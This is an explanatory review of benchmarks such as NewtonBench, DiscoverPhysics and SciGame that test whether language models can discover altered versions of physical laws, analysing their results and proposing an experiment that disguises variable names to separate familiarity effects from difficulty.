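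The other set, LSR-Synth, has 128 equations that combine known scientific terms with invented ones. According to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), a language model proposed the terms, software checked that the equations could be solved, another model judged whether they were new, and experts judged whether they were plausible. The model being tested can't have memorized the whole equation, so LSR-Synth protects better against recall. But both sets provide a fixed table of data, so the model never has to decide what to measure.

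NewtonBench lets models run their own experiments. Zheng and colleagues started with 12 real laws and made 108 altered ones by changing exponents and operations. In an easy version of gravity, the exponent on distance becomes 1.5. A medium version also squares the product of the masses, and a hard version replaces that product with a sum:

*F* = *G*′ (*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>)² / *r*<sup>1.5</sup>

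Each altered law appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simplest, the model measures the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system. For the speed of sound, the model might choose a gas and the distance to a wall, then receive only the time an echo takes to return. If the wall is 85 metres away and the echo takes 0.5 seconds, the speed is 2 × 85 / 0.5 = 340 metres per second. The model has to calculate the speed this way before it can work out how the speed depends on the gas.

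Models could run up to 10 rounds of experiments with 20 sets of inputs in each. An answer counted as correct if the formula had the right form, whatever the value of its constants. The table gives the results for models without a code interpreter.

| Model | Law alone, easy | Law alone, hard | Complex system, easy | Complex system, hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 72.9% | 40.3% | 75.9% |
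| GPT-5-mini | 89.6% | 60.4% | 50.0% | 4.9% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2% | 36.8% | 40.3% | 2.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 5.8% |

These are 2025 models, and GPT-5 could already recover most altered laws when it could measure them directly. It had much more trouble with the surrounding system than with further changes to the law. Even the smallest amount of measurement noise that Zheng and colleagues added cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13% to 15%.

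Giving the stronger models a code interpreter slightly lowered their accuracy. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models used it to refine a formula that fitted fairly well instead of looking for a better one, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

NewtonBench can't measure a familiarity gap because it doesn't include the original laws. Its harder versions are both more complicated and further from the familiar law, so either difference could cause a fall in accuracy from easy to hard.

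### Worlds with unfamiliar concepts

NewtonBench solves part of the problem for the model by supplying the relevant quantities, such as masses and distances. The model then has to find the formula that connects them. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 22 simulated worlds in which the model may have to discover that its description of the world is missing something. Some worlds contain invisible particles or an extra dimension, and in another the force between particles periodically reverses.

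The model places test particles, chooses when to measure them and receives their positions and velocities. It then submits a short explanation of the physics and a program that predicts how particles move. To pass, the model needs a normalized prediction error below 10% and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for its explanation, which another language model grades using a scoring guide written by people.

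| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Passed at least once in five | Average explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 |

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, and they kept improving with more rounds of experiments, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds. Claude's explanations kept improving up to 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think that GPT-5.5 tended to settle on one kind of law early and then adjust the numbers in it. That would resemble applying a familiar method to an altered contract, although the law a model settles on may not be a familiar one.

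Both models consistently failed in worlds with important hidden structure. Wiemann and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to too little experimentation. For example, a model may miss that a force reverses if it measures the force at too few points in time. The failures are therefore weak evidence of recall. The prompt also includes a warning that the laws may differ from real ones, so the test doesn't show whether the models would notice an unannounced change.

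*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes 14 scenes that each change one physical law and one control scene with ordinary physics, a room with three balls that behave normally. Such a control can help show how much of the difficulty comes from experimenting in a simulator.

### Famous and recent laws compared

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) paired original laws with altered ones and included laws that the models were unlikely to have seen. It used 20 historical laws, such as Coulomb's law of electric force and Boyle's law of gases, and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the reported training cutoffs of all nine models. Each law had one altered version with the same inputs and limits on experiments. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that neither formula in a pair could pass the prediction test for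 the other.

In the main comparison, a model received four measurements and had to find the formula. It passed if all its predictions on hidden inputs were accurate enough and its formula exactly matched the true one. Zhao and colleagues report average success rates of 58.6% for the original historical laws and 0% for the altered versions. For the recent laws, the rates were 21.3% for the originals and 8.9% for the altered versions.

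The first and third averages don't match the individual results in the same paper. No model scored above 20.8% on the recent originals, so the models' average can't be 21.3%. The table below includes averages recalculated from the nine models' results. "Accurate predictions" doesn't require an exact formula.

| Laws | Exact formula, reported | Exact formula, recalculated | Accurate predictions, recalculated |
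|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, original | 58.6% | 52.4% | 83.5% |
| Historical, altered | 0% | 0% | 13.7% |
| Recent, original | 21.3% | 17.0% | 52.5% |
| Recent, altered | 8.9% | 8.6% | 25.8% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may keep models from accepting the altered ones. Without any measurements, the models gave the exact formula for an average of 30% of the historical originals and none of the recent ones. This is a useful check for recall, and it explains much of the difference in results between the two sets of originals. It doesn't show that recalling a law made its altered version harder to find.

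**Too few measurements.** Four measurements may not be enough to determine an altered law. Suppose a model knows that a force depends on two charges and a distance, each raised to some power:

*F* = *C* *q*<sub>1</sub><sup>*a*</sup> *q*<sub>2</sub><sup>*b*</sup> *r*<sup>*c*</sup>

This formula has four unknowns (*C*, *a*, *b* and *c*), so four well-chosen measurements are just enough. If the two charges also interact in some further way, there is at least one more unknown, and many formulas will fit the four measurements perfectly. Zhao and colleagues list such interactions among their changes to the historical laws, along with new exponents and correction terms. A model that remembers Coulomb's law can use the four measurements to confirm it, but even a model that considers other formulas could not identify the altered law from data that fit several of them.

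Zhao and colleagues say that four measurements are not enough to determine the altered forms. On the altered recent laws, GPT-6 Astra's predictions were accurate 41.7% of the time with four measurements and 65.3% of the time with eight.

**The exact formula.** The scoring also understates how well the models handled altered laws. The results below are for GPT-6 Astra, first with four fixed measurements and then with experiments it chose itself.

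| Laws | Four measurements: accurate predictions | Four measurements: exact formula | Own experiments: accurate predictions | Own experiments: exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, original | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Historical, altered | 20.0% | 0% | 95.0% | 1.7% |
| Recent, original | 90.3% | 20.8% | 100% | 19.4% |
| Recent, altered | 41.7% | 9.7% | 98.6% | 16.7% |

When GPT-6 Astra could choose its experiments, it made accurate predictions for the altered historical laws 95% of the time but almost never found their exact form. A model still using Coulomb's law could not have made those predictions. Zhao and colleagues found that strong models tended to fit the data with polynomials, which can be accurate over the tested range without matching the true law's form.

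NewtonBench is further evidence that models can recover altered versions of famous laws. It also alters Coulomb's law, Hooke's law of springs and the law of radioactive decay, and GPT-5 found the right form of about 90% of its easy altered laws. But it allowed up to 200 measurements and ignored the values of constants when scoring answers.

### What the recent laws can control for

The recent laws are a rough matched control for the historical ones. Reported accuracy fell by 12.4 points on the recent laws and 58.6 points on the historical laws, so this comparison would put the effect of familiarity at 46.2 points.

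The zero score makes that subtraction unreliable. If every altered law had been impossible, the drops would have been 58.6 and 21.3 points, still a difference of 37.3 points. A zero also doesn't show whether the models came close to the right formula or never considered it.

The scores for accurate predictions are less affected by this problem because none of the averages is zero. They still fell much more for the historical laws (69.8 points) than for the recent ones (26.7 points).

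But the two sets of laws were altered in different ways, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the recent alterations change how one or two inputs affect the result and keep the rest of the formula the same. Many of the altered formulas also give the same values as the originals at both ends of the permitted range. For example, the original formula for the temperature at which a mineral changes structure is a straight line, 533 + 2.4 × pressure, and the altered one is a curve with the same endpoints. The historical changes may simply have been larger or harder to find.

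A different task in SciGame provides better evidence about familiarity. Here the model receives both the original formula *g* and the altered formula *g*′, combined with an unknown number *s*:

prediction = (1 − *s*) × *g* + *s* × *g*′

The true value of *s* is always 0 or 1. In the gravity example, the original formula predicts 25 newtons and the altered one 35.4, so a measurement of 35.4 newtons shows that *s* = 1. One measurement can be enough to determine *s*, and the model doesn't have to invent a formula. The table gives the rate of accurate predictions with four measurements.

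| Model | Historical, original | Historical, altered | Recent, original | Recent, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 77.8% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 68.1% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 96.7% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.0% | 45.0% | 55.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 86.7% | 40.0% | 48.6% | 33.3% |

The four strongest models lost at most 5 points on the altered historical laws, which is good evidence that they can set aside a famous law when given an alternative. The other five lost between 38 and 50 points on the historical laws, compared with 11 to 25 on the recent ones. Those models were given the same pair of formulas whichever one was true, so a preference for the familiar formula could plausibly explain the larger loss. The altered historical formulas may also have been harder to evaluate or copy into the final answer, so it is uncertain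 how much of the loss came from that preference.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The clearest experiment would disguise the law, as with the renamed convertible note. The tester would write two versions each of the original law and the altered law. One version would describe masses, distance and gravitational force. The other would use the same measurements but call the quantities *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*.

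The invented scores below illustrate what each explanation predicts.

| Law | Names | If familiarity holds the model back | If the altered law is only harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Familiar | 95% | 95% |
| Original | Neutral | 80% | 80% |
| Altered | Familiar | 45% | 60% |
| Altered | Neutral | 60% | 60% |

The last two rows use the same equations and data, so neither the complexity of the law nor a shortage of measurements can explain a difference in their scores. The tester should still make the altered law simple enough that scores stay well above zero, and provide enough measurements to rule out competing formulas. Scoring the predictions, the form of the equation and its constants separately would also help.

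*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) presents simulated physics problems that let a tester control how much background information a model receives, although a test of recall would also need altered versions of familiar laws.

Familiar names can also help with an altered law. A model that recognizes gravity may correctly guess that the masses multiply each other, even if it gets the exponent on distance wrong. This help could cancel out the harm, leaving the two altered versions with the same score. The tester should therefore count how often the model submits the original law under each set of names. SciGame sorts failures into six categories, such as incorrect relations and misread evidence, but none records whether the wrong formula was the familiar one.
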